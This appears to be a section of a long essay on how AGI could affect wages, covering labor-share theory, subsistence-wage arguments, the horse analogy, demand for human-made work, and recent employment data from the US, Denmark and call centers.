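### When a falling labor share comes with higher wages

A smaller labor share is often taken as bad news for workers, but Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, argue that it has usually been good for their pay. Their starting point is that the average wage equals the labor share times output per hour of work:

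w = λ × (Y/L)

Automation lowers the labor share, λ, which directly reduces wages, but it also raises output per hour, which increases them. Autor and Kausik prove that, in a competitive economy with constant returns, the labor share at which wages are highest depends only on the amount of capital per hour of work. More automation raises wages while the labor share is above that level and lowers them once it is below.

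They then fit a standard production formula to data from the United States and eleven other industrialized countries and conclude that the labor share is too high in all twelve. For the United States, they estimate that lowering the share by 1% of its value (say, from 60% to 59.4%) raises wages by 2.4%. They attribute about 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling labor share. In the other countries, the share rose slightly between 1995 and 2021, which they estimate reduced wage growth by about 6%.

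The theorem is more convincing than the estimates. In the simplest case of the formula, a 1% fall in the labor share raises wages by (λ × ln k − 1)%, where λ is the labor share and k is the value of capital per hour worked. Measuring capital in cents instead of dollars multiplies k by 100, which adds 4.6 to ln k. With a labor share of around 60%, that would more than double the estimated effect, although the economy hasn't changed. This happens because the calculation holds the general level of productivity fixed while the labor share changes, and what counts as "fixed" depends on the units. The estimates are therefore weak evidence about how much workers would gain from a further fall in the labor share.

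They are weaker still as a guide to AGI, because they come from economies in which machines always needed people. In the invented economy, while machines still can't do accounting, going from no compute to 400 units cuts the labor share from 100% to 50% and doubles the wage. When machines learn accounting in an economy with 10,000 units, the share falls from 50% to 3.8% and the wage drops by 80%. A falling labor share therefore doesn't show workers whether their wages are rising or falling, which they can only learn by looking at wages as well.

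Autor and Kausik's result applies only when better technology or more capital causes the labor share to fall. If the share falls because companies have gained the power to charge higher prices or hold down pay, wages fall too, and nothing offsets the loss. Even when wages rise, a larger share of the economy's income goes to the owners of capital, and most workers own little capital. Autor and Kausik compare this with countries rich in minerals, where a monarch or a few oligarchs often control the wealth and democracy has a poor record. Their counterexample is Norway, which puts its oil profits into a national fund that plausibly benefits most of its citizens.

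## Whether wages could fall below the cost of living

In Restrepo's model, the wage settles at the cost of the compute that could replace the worker, which may not be enough to cover food and rent. People who expect wages to stay comfortable usually appeal to comparative advantage, which gives some protection, but less than they tend to claim.

Suppose a person can write one report or cook two meals in an hour, and a unit of AI can write 100 reports or cook 50 meals. The person gives up half a report to cook a meal, while the AI gives up two reports. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in cooking and should cook, even though the AI is 25 times faster at it. Whether the person can live on the wage depends on the price of AI, because the AI could make the same two meals in 0.04 hours. If an hour of AI costs $10, nobody will pay more than $0.40 for an hour of the person's cooking,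 or $0.10 for an hour of their report writing. If an hour of AI costs $1,000, the cooking can earn up to $40 an hour.

Everyone has a comparative advantage in something, but trade already leaves many people short of a decent living. Charles Dillon's *On comparative advantage and AGI* mentions that about a billion people in Africa, 78% of the population, can't afford a healthy diet.

People can count on finding work at some wage only if the equipment they need is cheap enough to rent. The cook needs a kitchen, and an AI could make 50 meals an hour in the same kitchen. If kitchens become scarce enough to rent for more than about $0.42 an hour, the two meals the cook makes in that hour no longer cover the rent, and hiring the cook isn't worthwhile even if the cook works for free.

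The economics blogger Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, argues that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at everything, as long as something limits AI without limiting people. Compute is such a limit, because human brains don't use it. In his example, an hour's appointment with an AI doctor is worth $1,000 and one with a human doctor $200, but the same compute would earn $2,000 in electrical engineering. Using the compute on patients would earn $1,000 less, so the human doctor keeps the job. Energy and land don't meet this condition, because people need them too.

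Smith also claims that no amount of compute could undo this, since a richer society would bid up the price of AI's best uses. Smith seems to confuse the value of all AI with the value of one more hour of it. If compute became so plentiful that an extra hour earned only $200 in engineering, a human doctor who does a fifth as much work per hour as the AI could charge no more than $40 an hour, which would be a large pay cut even though total wealth would be enormous.

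### When land and energy run short

How far the value of an extra AI-hour falls depends on what else is scarce. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), a newsletter for Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett argues that AI workers could multiply much faster than the things they work with. A simple version of his argument uses the formula

Y = L^0.6 × T^0.4

Here Y is output, L is the number of workers (people plus AIs that can each do a person's work), and T is everything else that production needs, such as land, energy and factories. In a competitive market, the wage is what one more worker adds to output:

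w = 0.6 × (T/L)^0.4

If AIs increase the workforce a hundredfold and T stays the same, output rises almost sixteenfold, but the wage falls to 100^−0.4, or about 16%, of its old level. Someone who earned $50,000 a year would then earn about $7,900.

In an economy without AI, wages can't stay below subsistence for long, because workers starve and the resulting shortage of labor raises pay again. Barnett points out that this floor disappears once AIs can do the work, because the lowest sustainable wage then depends on the cost of running an AI. Suppose a person needs $20 a day to live, while an AI that does the same job costs $2 a day in electricity and hardware. Owners have a reason to keep adding AIs as long as each one brings in more than $2 a day, so the wage can fall to $2. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, a 2026 paper on AI as a perfect substitute for labor, likewise finds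 that as AI accumulates, its rental price and the wage fall together.

The cost of living could rise while wages fall. Land used for solar panels or data centers can't also grow wheat, so a large enough population of AIs would make food more expensive.

Barnett expects the scarce input to change over time. At first, it may be ordinary capital. Doubling the American railroad network would take decades of planning and permits, while the world's compute doubles every few years, and recently grew even faster, tripling in 2025. In the long run, he expects land and energy to be the limit, because technology can't improve forever. Productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per worker by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

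In January 2025, Barnett put the chance that wages will fall below subsistence at roughly 1 in 3 by 2045 and 2 in 3 by 2125. He makes clear that these are guesses. The argument from physical limits can't support the 2045 forecast, because a limit that might bind in a thousand years is no reason to expect wages to crash within twenty. That forecast has to rest on AI workers increasing faster than ordinary capital, and Barnett thinks new technology could keep wages up for many years after AGI arrives.

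### What could keep wages up

In this formula, the wage wouldn't change if T also grew a hundredfold. If T grew tenfold, the wage would fall by 60% instead of 84%. Better technology could make up the whole 84% loss by multiplying output 6.3 times, which would take 93 years at 2% growth a year or 19 years at 10%. Growth might be faster because people expect AI to speed up research.

The size of the wage cut also depends on the exponent on T. An exponent of 0.4 treats factories and railroads as fixed along with land. If AIs can build factories as fast as they multiply, only land and minerals stay fixed. If the owners of land and minerals receive 10% of income, a hundredfold expansion of labor and capital cuts the wage by 37%. That would be painful, but most people in a rich country would still earn enough to eat.

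However, even a small fixed share can greatly reduce wages over time. Korinek and Suh add minerals with a 10% share to the most favorable of their four scenarios for workers, where some tasks always remain for people. Wages would otherwise grow forever, but with the minerals they peak after about ten years, and labor stops being scarce after 25 years. Eventually, a worker earns only as much as a unit of capital must earn to be worth replacing when it wears out, which is another form of Barnett's floor.

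Their next extension gives the opposite result. When machines also do the research, technology improves faster and faster, and past a certain level of automation, wages rise without limit along with output. Korinek and Suh expect both automated research and fixed resources to have an effect, with fixed resources eventually holding back research as well as production, but they have no model that combines the two. The theory alone therefore can't tell us whether stagnation or limitless wage growth will come first.

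In *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, the economist Maxwell Tabarrok (2025) points out that wages rose over the past three centuries even as population growth, cities and global trade exposed the average worker to tens or hundreds of millions of new competitors, many of them better at every task. This is a good point against the idea that more capable competitors must make everyone else poor. But those competitors had to earn a human living, and they arrived slowly enough for capital and technology to keep up, whereas AIs can be copied as fast as someone can build the hardware.

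In his follow-up, *What About The Horses?* (2025), Tabarrok objects mainly that Barnett treats AIs as perfect substitutes for people, which would require an AI to replace the same number of people in every job. An AI that replaces ten programmers would also have to replace exactly ten mechanics and ten piano teachers. Real AI is much further ahead in some jobs than in others, and Tabarrok argues that this leaves room for people to specialize and trade.

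The cook example shows that imperfect substitution isn't enough to keep wages above the cost of living. The AI is 100 times better at reports but only 25 times better at meals, so it isn't a perfect substitute in Tabarrok's sense, yet the cook still earns only $0.40. Uneven ability protects wages only while AI-hours are too valuable to spend on cooking. Once there are enough AI-hours for both jobs, each person's work is worth a fixed number of them, as in Restrepo's economy, and the wage falls with the price of AI.

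Tabarrok has better arguments. He points out that farmers still make a living although food has become very cheap, because tractors let each of them produce much more, and he expects AI to lead to many inventions that do the same for other workers. He also expects the people who own AI to spend much of their new income on things that people make. He says that none of this is a mathematical proof. He would worry about fairly expensive robots with roughly human intelligence, which could take over many jobs without adding much to technology or income. So far AI has developed almost the other way round, proving famous theorems but showing limited skill in physical work.

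### The assumption that decides the matter

The most useful guide to this dispute is *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* (Trammell, 2025), a post by the economist from Patel's interview. It covers what happens to wages when machines are abundant and can produce everything without people. The result depends on how output responds when labor and capital both double, and on whether machines still make people a little more productive or replace them one for one.

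| When labor and capital double, output | Machines still help people a little | Machines simply replace people |
|---|---|---|
| less than doubles | unclear | wages fall |
| doubles | wages rise | unclear |
| more than doubles | wages rise | wages rise |

Only one of the six cases, Barnett's, reliably lowers wages. Barnett replied that the conditions in that case were almost exactly the ones he had described. Trammell thinks people often reach the pessimistic conclusion without noticing what it requires. They ask why anyone would hire them when a robot can do the job for a kilowatt-hour of electricity. But if nothing else is scarce, electricity becomes expensive because a kilowatt-hour can now produce a great deal, so the person's wage needn't fall.

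Caselli and Manning reach a similar result with a more general argument. *Robot Arithmetic* (2017) shows that new technology raises the average wage under four assumptions: doubling all inputs doubles output, markets are competitive, interest rates stay constant, and machines don't become more expensive relative to consumer goods. The main exception they mention is a scarce resource other than labor, such as a rare earth needed to make robots, whose owners could collect the gains.

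Their assumption about interest rates is easy to miss, and it could well be false under AGI. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, full automation raises the yearly return on capital from 4% to 40% after wear and tear, and wages collapse even though nothing is in fixed supply. Trammell warns against taking the size of that collapse seriously. He says he has confirmed with Korinek that the method used to calculate the final wage has no particular justification, and that other reasonable choices would give very different figures.

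He also describes how wages could fall without a shortage of land. If fully automatic production improves faster than the tools that people use, investors will move their money from those tools into automatic production. Benzell raised the same danger about the no-AGI zone. A cook, for example, would become poorer because of losing the oven, not because rent had risen. Trammell told Barnett that this makes him, if anything, more pessimistic about wages than Barnett is.

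Still, whether wages could fall below subsistence depends mostly on whether the supply of things that both AIs and people need can grow as fast as the number of AIs. If it can, it is hard to explain why wages would collapse to the cost of running an AI. Natural resources now take a small share of income, so Trammell considers the pressure from their scarcity weak in an economy not too different from today's. That pressure would be much stronger in an economy with a hundred times as many workers.

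Smith accepts that energy is the weak point in his argument. He is reassured by Rock's law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, because it suggests that chip production is limited by resources people don't need for food or fuel. But Rock's law describes the cost of a factory, not of the computing it produces, and the world's compute has grown very fast despite it. When he republished the post in 2026, Smith added that it could be read as a case for some legal limit on the land and energy that data centers use.

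### The comparison with horses

Horses are the standard example of workers whose labor stopped covering the cost of their keep. England had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924. The economic historian Gregory Clark, quoted in *Will smarter computers replace humans?* (2008), writes that there was always a wage at which all of them could have stayed employed, but "that wage was so low that it did not pay for their ...". *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) reports that the number of horses and mules on American farms fell from 26.7 million in 1918 to under 3 million by 1960.

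Before that, horses had stayed in work despite new machines. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* reports that the railway between Liverpool and Manchester cut the daily coaches on that route from 29 to one within about three years. But trains also brought goods and passengers to stations, and horses were needed to carry them the rest of the way. The number of horses working in British transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. In 1900, an economist could have accurately cited a long record of new jobs for horses, much as people now cite new jobs for humans. That record ended when engines could do nearly all of a horse's work instead of part of it.

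The same essay explains why comparative advantage didn't keep horses in work. Suppose a horse can plow one acre a day or haul five ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile), while a tractor can plow five acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The horse should plow, because each acre it plows frees the tractor to haul another ten ton-miles. But if hauling ten ton-miles earns less than the horse's daily upkeep, the farmer does better without the horse.

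Horses were expensive to keep. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that a grown farm horse ate the produce of about three acres a year, and that working animals on farms and elsewhere consumed the crops from about 27% of the country's harvested acreage. Horses also took time to look after, and by 1944 tractors were saving American farmers about 760 million hours a year in animal care. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, which helped keep horses in use, but it didn't reduce the cost of stables, vets or the farmer's time.

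People's upkeep could be a bigger problem than horses' was. Tractors didn't need feed, so every horse they replaced left more for the rest. The land needed to feed horses and mules fell from 93 million acres in 1915 to 5 million in 1960. AIs would compete with people for some of the same energy and land, so the cost of living could rise as people's work lost value.

Tractors also replaced horses slowly enough that the change looked harmless for a long time. In 1940, 53% of American farms had horses or mules but no tractor, and under 5% had a tractor but no horses or mules. By 1954, the figures were 17% and 38%. A reader of the horse essay suggests that horses also declined because the world was rebuilt around cars until there was nowhere left to tie up a horse. People might similarly become less useful in a company where most of their colleagues are AIs that exchange messages far faster than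 a person can read them.

The comparison with horses is weakest on ownership, because people can own land and horses can't. In the example with a hundredfold workforce, suppose output was originally 1 per person, with 0.6 going to wages and 0.4 to the owners of land and other fixed resources. After the expansion, a person with no property earns about 0.1. Someone who also owns an average share of the resources receives about 6.4, more than six times as much as before, even if they own no AIs. This is why Barnett insists that his forecast is about wages, not welfare, and why he remains broadly optimistic.

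People, unlike horses, have property rights, but property helps only those who own some, and only as long as others respect those rights. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) allows for an economy in which people and autonomous AIs build up capital side by side, provided the AIs respect human property rights.

People can also vote, and Smith doubts that governments would let AI companies buy so much energy that citizens starved, though he knows that markets have had similar effects. Agribusiness takes most of the water in the Colorado River, sometimes leaving households short. Growing crops for export probably worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s, when Indians lived under colonial rule and had little say in the matter.

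A limit on AI's use of land needn't cost much. In the same example, suppose voters reserve a tenth of all land and other resources for human workers. Wages then fall by 60% instead of 84%, which leaves them two and a half times higher than in an open market, and the economy gives up only about 2% of its output. The reserve is so cheap because human workers are now a hundredth of the workforce, and the AIs barely miss what they lose. (The calculation assumes that a government can enforce the limit, and that AI companies don't move to a country without one.)

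Finally, the United States still had 5.3 million horses in 1999, more than in the last years of farm work. People kept almost all of them for recreation, where tractors could not replace them.

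## Whether people would still pay for work done by humans

Some human work may be safe from machines because buyers value the fact that a human does it, just as people who keep horses for recreation value the horse itself. This is called relational work. People who buy tickets to hear a pianist, for example, would feel cheated by a hidden recording, even a flawless one. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas counts the work of performers, tailors, therapists, teachers and nurses as relational.

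A job can be relational even if machines do most of it. When he spoke to Patel, Imas gave the example of a doctor whose insurance forms and phone calls a machine handles, while patients pay extra for a person to deliver the diagnosis and offer support. (A doctor who did only that could see many more patients a day, so the number of doctors might still fall.)

Relational work would raise the cap on wages in Restrepo's economy. Without it, a musician could charge at most 2.50, the cost of the compute that could replace them. If listeners will pay 1 more for a human than for an equally good machine, the limit rises to 3.50. If that premium grows as listeners get richer, the musician's pay can keep growing too.

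### How spending could shift toward people

Farms employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employ less than 2% today. Machines made food cheap, but people can eat only so much, so they spent the savings on other things. Imas expects AI to make most goods cheap too, and spending to move to relational work. In a study he cites, Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri attribute more than three quarters of such shifts in the past to people getting richer and the rest to changes in relative prices.

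Trammell offers a simple formula for how this could raise the labor share, though he doubts that it will, in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). Suppose that a typical person's satisfaction is

u = N(1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Here K is the amount of machine-made goods per person, L is the amount of human work, fixed at 1, and N is the most satisfaction that machine-made goods can provide. Prices are proportional to the satisfaction that one more unit brings. If N and K are both 10, a unit of machine-made goods costs the same as a unit of human work. People buy ten units of goods for each unit of work, so labor gets 1/11 of their spending, or 9%. If K rises to 100 and N stays at 10, machine-made goods already provide nearly all the satisfaction they can, so their price collapses. Labor's share rises to 99%, although human work provides only a small part of people's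 satisfaction.

In 2022, the richest fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much overall as the poorest fifth, but the ratio was much larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. This doesn't show that they were paying specifically for a human to do the work. A family that hires a tutor may want a person, or it may want the best teaching available, which until recently only a person could provide. Imas counts nearly 50 million American jobs in care, education, hospitality and similar fields, and many of them may exist only because no machine could do the work.

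Starbucks is a better test, because machines that make coffee have existed for years. The company automated more of the work, decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per store. But its chief executive also credited ceramic cups and comfortable seats.

If machines do all other work, the labor share is the part of total spending that pays for relational work. Total spending includes investment, so if half of all income goes into building more machines and people spend 30% of the rest on human work, the labor share is 15%. Patel raised a related worry, that money people spend on machine-made goods flows into a machine economy where none of it is spent on human work, such as a barista's. Imas accepts that the labor share may fall, and claims only that it will stay substantial. He also thinks his argument works best for rich countries, where rising incomes can pay for the change.

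### What buyers pay when they know who made something

Imas bases much of his case on experiments about exclusivity. Imas and Madarász (2020), in *Mimetic Dominance and the Economics of Exclusion*, propose that people value a thing more when others want it and can't have it. In experiments Imas describes, people would pay roughly twice as much for the same product when they learned that a random group would be unable to get it.

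He and Graelin Mandel then had people bid real money for art prints. Some bidders heard that a person had made the print and others that AI had, and the print was either the only copy or one of 500. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of the human-made print and 21% to that of the AI-made one. Imas concludes that people see anything AI makes as easy to reproduce, however few copies exist. (He told Patel that the number of copies made no difference for the AI print, but the 21% in his essay is more specific and probably the better guide.)

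These percentages imply a fairly modest advantage for the human artist. If the human-made and AI-made prints sold for the same price when each was one of 500 copies, the human-made print would sell for 19% more than the AI-made one when each was the only copy. Imas told Patel that bidders valued the single human-made print much more than the single AI-made one, but his essay gives neither prices nor the number of bidders. The experiment also shows that people will pay extra for an exclusive object made by AI, and a company can promise to make only one copy.

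Many other experiments show people the same work under different labels. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews studies in which people liked paintings less, and rated them less beautiful and less valuable, when they believed AI had made them. In one study, this happened even though participants said the works were indistinguishable. The usual explanations are that people value the effort behind a work, its connection to its maker, and the maker's capacity to feel. Columbia Business School's *Why AI Art Leaves Us Unimpressed* describes five studies in which art and poems labeled as AI-made inspired less awe and less empathy. According to ProMarket's *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (2026), listeners enjoy AI songs, and even prefer them, until they learn that AI made them.

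However, people can rate work highly or say they would pay for it without spending any money. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, compared what people say with what they do. They had ChatGPT write a short story in the style of the author Jason Brown and recruited more than 650 people to read it. As they explain in Stuff (2025), people said they preferred stories by humans, but most spent as much time and money on a story labeled AI-written as on one labeled human-written.

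The largest recent test with real payments also found no premium for human work. *Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) set up a small market for computer games with 1,025 participants. Human designers started from a plain game, such as falling blocks, and improved it by sending three rounds of instructions to an AI that wrote the code. For the competing games, an AI wrote the instructions in a single message, without trying the result. Buyers stated the most they would pay to play the new version for at least a minute instead of the plain one.

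In the first of the three studies, buyers would pay an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the human designers' games. Games by professionals from creative fields, including 51 who made video games for a living or worked in the industry, did better than the amateurs' games but worse than the AI's. Buyers also rated the AI's games as more creative. Before seeing the AI's idea, the professionals had predicted that their games would sell for 17 cents more than the AI's.

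Telling buyers who had designed each game made almost no difference. Across the studies, the AI's games were worth 6.8 cents more than the human-designed ones when buyers didn't know the designer, and 6.0 cents more when they did. Knowing that a game had a human designer therefore added 0.8 cents to its value, which is indistinguishable from zero. The designer would still have to charge 6 cents less than the AI to make a sale. Buyers who saw the labels correctly recalled them for 93% of games, so they had paid attention to them. Buyers who didn't see labels thought the AI's games were as likely to have a human designer as the human-designed ones, so they hadn't guessed which were which. Telling buyers that their money would go to the designer didn't help either.

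A rough calculation from these figures suggests the experiment could have missed a premium of 6 or 7 cents, which is not trivial for a game worth about 40 cents. The human designers also relied on AI for the code, so buyers were comparing a person who used AI with AI alone. And they were buying a minute's entertainment from a stranger. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that buyers might care more if they knew the designer, and that the result may not apply to star musicians or authors. The result is probably a good guide to phone games and stock illustrations but a poor one to therapy.

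Demand for human therapists depends a lot on who pays, because an insurer may care only whether the client's symptoms improve. Suppose a session costs $150 with a human and $5 with an equally effective AI, and the insurer covers only the AI. The AI is then free to the client, who would choose a human only if the human's presence were worth $150 to them. Many people who prefer a human therapist couldn't afford one.

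### New things for machines to make

In Trammell's formula, labor's share rose to 99% because machines produced more and more of the same goods. He thinks machines will also invent new goods, which raises N, the most satisfaction that machine-made goods can provide. If N rises to 100 along with K, people want the hundredth unit of machine-made goods as much as they used to want the tenth. Labor's share then falls from 9% to 1%, and nearly all income goes to the owners of machines. The worker isn't poorer, because a unit of human work still buys one unit of machine-made goods, and the goods are better.

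Trammell imagines economists in Mongolia in the year 1000. They might have predicted that people would one day spend all their money on singers, since people could only use so many horses, yurts and cheeses, while a song would always take a singer's time. A thousand years later, people spend almost nothing on singers, because cars and smartphones offer things that no number of horses could. In the United States, wages in arts, entertainment and recreation make up less than 0.6% of national income.

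He makes the same point with Coca-Cola. If the only other soda were 7Up, and it became ever more plentiful while Coke stayed scarce, people would eventually spend most of their soda money on Coke. But companies invented hundreds of other sodas, and original Coke's share of American soda sales fell from more than 50% in 1940 to less than 20%. Being human might similarly be one attractive feature among many. This comparison is weaker than the Mongolian one, because a new soda is much more like Coke than a machine is like a friend or a teacher.

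Cunningham, another economist, sees the same pattern in the past 200 years in his draft essay *Taking AGI Literally*. People used to rely on the local tailor, musician, actor and furniture-maker, and now they buy furniture from a catalog, listen to recordings and watch television. AI will let them replace many more human services. Cunningham adds that even a strong preference for work done by people would affect only who gets the income. In his scenario, the output of everything else would still double every year.

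Imas replies that the tailors and musicians lost their customers when most households were poor. A family that could barely afford shirts bought the cheap ones. Once machine-made goods are cheap enough and people are rich enough, he expects them to return to goods with a human touch, as the rich already do. Trammell answers in the comments on Imas's essay that the rich have spent more on such things than the poor since the Dark Ages. People are now hundreds of times richer than they were then, yet the share they spend on human performers is still close to zero. He concludes that today's billionaires are a poor guide to what everyone will buy once they are that rich, because there will be new things to buy by then.

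Trammell seems to have the better argument about the labor share. Joachim Hubmer's study of American spending on 362 kinds of goods also gives him some direct evidence. Hubmer found that richer people spend a larger share of their money on goods that take a lot of human work to make, but that the labor share fell as the country grew richer because new technology let machines do more of the work. But we can't tell from the historical evidence what people would choose if the human and the machine cost the same, because the machine-made version was nearly always far cheaper. Singers are also only a small part of relational work. Machines have never been a real alternative to nurses or schoolteachers, so we can learn little from history about how many people would keep them.

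Trammell also argues that when a worker's only advantage is being human, customers have to spend time with that worker to benefit, and they could spend that time on something else. Many passengers already prefer Waymo's driverless cars to a ride with an Uber driver. Once they are rich enough, he argues, they wouldn't take the Uber even if it were free. People might similarly turn down free tickets to a play if machine-made entertainment becomes good enough. The argument applies less to teachers and nurses, because people may want to spend time with them.

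The wealthy might also hire people for status, as some now do with large household staffs. Trammell expects this to fade, because people can compete over who owns the most instead. Those who invest in companies will get richer than those who spend their money on servants, so over time investors will hold most of the wealth and their tastes will have more influence on demand.

### When only a human will do

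The athletes that Thompson and colleagues mention are one exception to Restrepo's assumption that compute can replace the human touch, and chess players are another. People spend more to watch humans play chess than to watch computers, even though computers play far better than any person.

But irreplaceable workers can still earn a tiny share of income. If sport is supplementary work in Restrepo's sense, athletes keep their jobs, but their pay eventually stops growing while the rest of the economy keeps growing. Sport also employs few people for the size of its audience, since millions can watch the same match. Trammell notes that a few top entertainers could keep the labor share from falling to zero without helping anyone else.

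Besides comparative advantage and customers' tastes, moral objections to AI could keep people in work. Some decisions may seem wrong to leave to a machine, however well it makes them. A defendant might object to a prison sentence from an AI because no person took responsibility for it, even if the AI's sentences were fairer on average. Better AI can't answer that objection, though it can answer the argument that human judges make fewer mistakes or explain themselves better. Moral reasons can also favor using AI. If an AI surgeon lost half as many patients as a human one, insisting on a human for other people's operations would be hard to defend.

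Moral objections could protect some jobs more firmly than taste does, because a legislature can write them into law. If the law requires a human judge, a court can't switch to a cheaper machine the way a customer can. Such a law may still protect few jobs, though. If an AI reads the evidence and drafts the rulings, one judge could sign as many as ten judges used to write, and might stop reading them carefully.

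### Measurements that could decide the question

Imas told Patel that "we don't have any data" on the preferences his argument depends on. He wants researchers to measure how much customers would pay for each service if machines did everything, and how much more if a human did one particular task, such as delivering a diagnosis. The figures would have to come from real purchases, because Abel and Johnson found a large gap between what people say and what they do. Heinrich et al. (2026) registered a test of this kind, *Valuing AI Art*, in June. They auction artworks and mugs with poems on them, and tell only some of the bidders whether a human or an AI created the work.

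How researchers present the choice can also change the result. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* found that people saw more creative value in a human-made work when they compared it with works labeled as AI-made than with other human-made works. An experiment that shows the two side by side may therefore find a larger premium for human work than buyers would pay in a shop without labels.

Most of the jobs would also be outside art. The most useful experiments would give patients, parents and therapy clients a choice between a human and an equally good AI at realistic prices, and would run until the AI was no longer a novelty. If people paid a large premium for human nurses and teachers, and paid more as their incomes rose, relational work could employ a large part of the workforce. If the premium were as small as it was for the computer games, it could support very few people once AI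 became cheap.

None of these experiments could settle Trammell's objection, because nobody can ask customers what they would give up for products that don't exist yet. Part of the answer would have to come from following the same households for years. If their incomes rise and machine-made goods become cheaper, but the households keep spending the extra money on new machine-made goods, Trammell is probably right, even if they would pay a premium for a human nurse.

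## What labor-market data and forecasts show

Employment records can show whether firms have started to need fewer people, but all of them come from economies without AGI. Most of the research also predates the strongest systems of late 2026. So the data show the effects of partial automation, such as a firm with five accountants giving its invoices to an AI, and provide little direct evidence about a machine that could do all the work.

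### Young workers in American payroll records

The best-known American study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ over 26 million people. It follows a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, which is an estimate of how much of the work a language model could do or help with. Bookkeeping clerks and receptionists are quite exposed, and construction workers are not. The measure doesn't show whether anyone in the occupation uses AI.

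The data show no sign of widespread job losses. Employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. It grew by about 4% even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89% of its old level instead of 110%). A year earlier this gap was 15%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

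A gap of this size barely affects total employment. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and about 57% of them worked in the exposed occupations at the start, so the missing jobs amount to at most 1.2% of all jobs in the sample.

The gap comes from firms hiring fewer young people. They didn't become more likely to part with the ones they already employed. In the accounting firm, this would mean that everyone keeps their job but the firm doesn't hire a new trainee.

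The best evidence that AI is involved comes from Anthropic's records of what people ask Claude to do. In some occupations, users mostly delegate whole tasks to the model, and in others they mostly collaborate with it. Employment of young workers was about 10% lower for each additional standard deviation of delegation. Collaboration had no such association, and was associated with slightly higher employment among workers over 40. Higher interest rates could explain a general slump in office jobs, but it is hard to see why they would particularly affect young people in the occupations where users delegate the most.

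Education is a more serious rival explanation. Young people's employment fell by 18 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of workers in each occupation who have degrees reduces the fall to 9 points. In a second sample, the adjustment reduces it from 19 points to 6, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The adjusted figures are better estimates of AI's effect if something else hurt recent graduates, such as poor schooling during the pandemic. But if AI mainly replaces what people learn at college, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect, and the unadjusted figures are better. These two possibilities are hard to separate in the data because graduates hold no more than 35% of the jobs in any of the least exposed occupations.

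The pandemic also distorted the trend. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the others in 2020 and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that decline reversed the pandemic gain, which was gone by late 2022. The decline then continued for more than three years, and the other 17 points still need an explanation.

The finding may also not hold for the whole country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 13.2 points in the ADP sample but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the smaller figure could be due to chance. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of their update, Brynjolfsson and his co-authors write that the discrepancy is concentrated in education, health care and public administration. They also say that estimates that account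 for each firm's overall hiring now depend more on how they are set up. They don't present any of their figures as the effect of AI, and 19% probably overstates AI's effect on young Americans in exposed jobs.

### Danish workplaces that use chatbots

Exposure shows what AI could do in an occupation, so a study of who actually uses it is a useful check. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed workers in 11 exposed occupations in Denmark, including accountants, software developers, teachers and office clerks. Their latest survey, from late 2024, has answers from 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. They linked these to official records of everyone's pay and hours through December 2024, and estimated the effect of chatbots as

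effect = (change for users) − (change for similar non-users)

If users' pay rose by 6% after ChatGPT appeared and similar non-users' pay also rose by 6%, the estimated effect is zero.

The estimated effects on earnings and hours are very close to zero, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%. This holds even for people who used chatbots daily or reported large time savings. Humlum and Vestergaard also found that young Danes in exposed occupations had lost ground, as in the American data. But workplaces that encouraged chatbot use hired and kept as many young workers as workplaces that didn't. This comparison is the strongest evidence against attributing the American gap to AI.

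However, subtracting one group from the other cancels any effect that reaches both. An accounting firm with no chatbots might stop hiring trainees because its clients now do their own tax forms with ChatGPT, or because it expects to buy an AI system next year, and the estimate would miss either effect. Firms that adopt AI early may also differ from other firms in ways that affect hiring. The data end in 2024, before AI agents were in wide use, and the American gap has widened since.

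At workplaces in the Danish survey that encouraged chatbots, paid for them and offered training, 93% of workers had used one at work and 19% said they saved more than an hour a day. Most users (85%) spent the time they saved on other tasks, and some took on new tasks because of AI, such as checking what it wrote. When someone fills a saved hour with more work for the same salary, the hours and earnings in official records don't change.

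Chatbot users were also more likely to change occupation, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other workers. Too few users switched to affect the average. The chatbot may not have caused the move, since ambitious people may be more likely both to try a chatbot and to look for a better job.

### Call centers

Customer support should be one of the first jobs that AI affects, because so much of it consists of answering the same questions. According to *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, global call center employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment was lower than a year earlier in each of the latest eight quarterly readings, but in none of the 62 before them, which go back to 2009.

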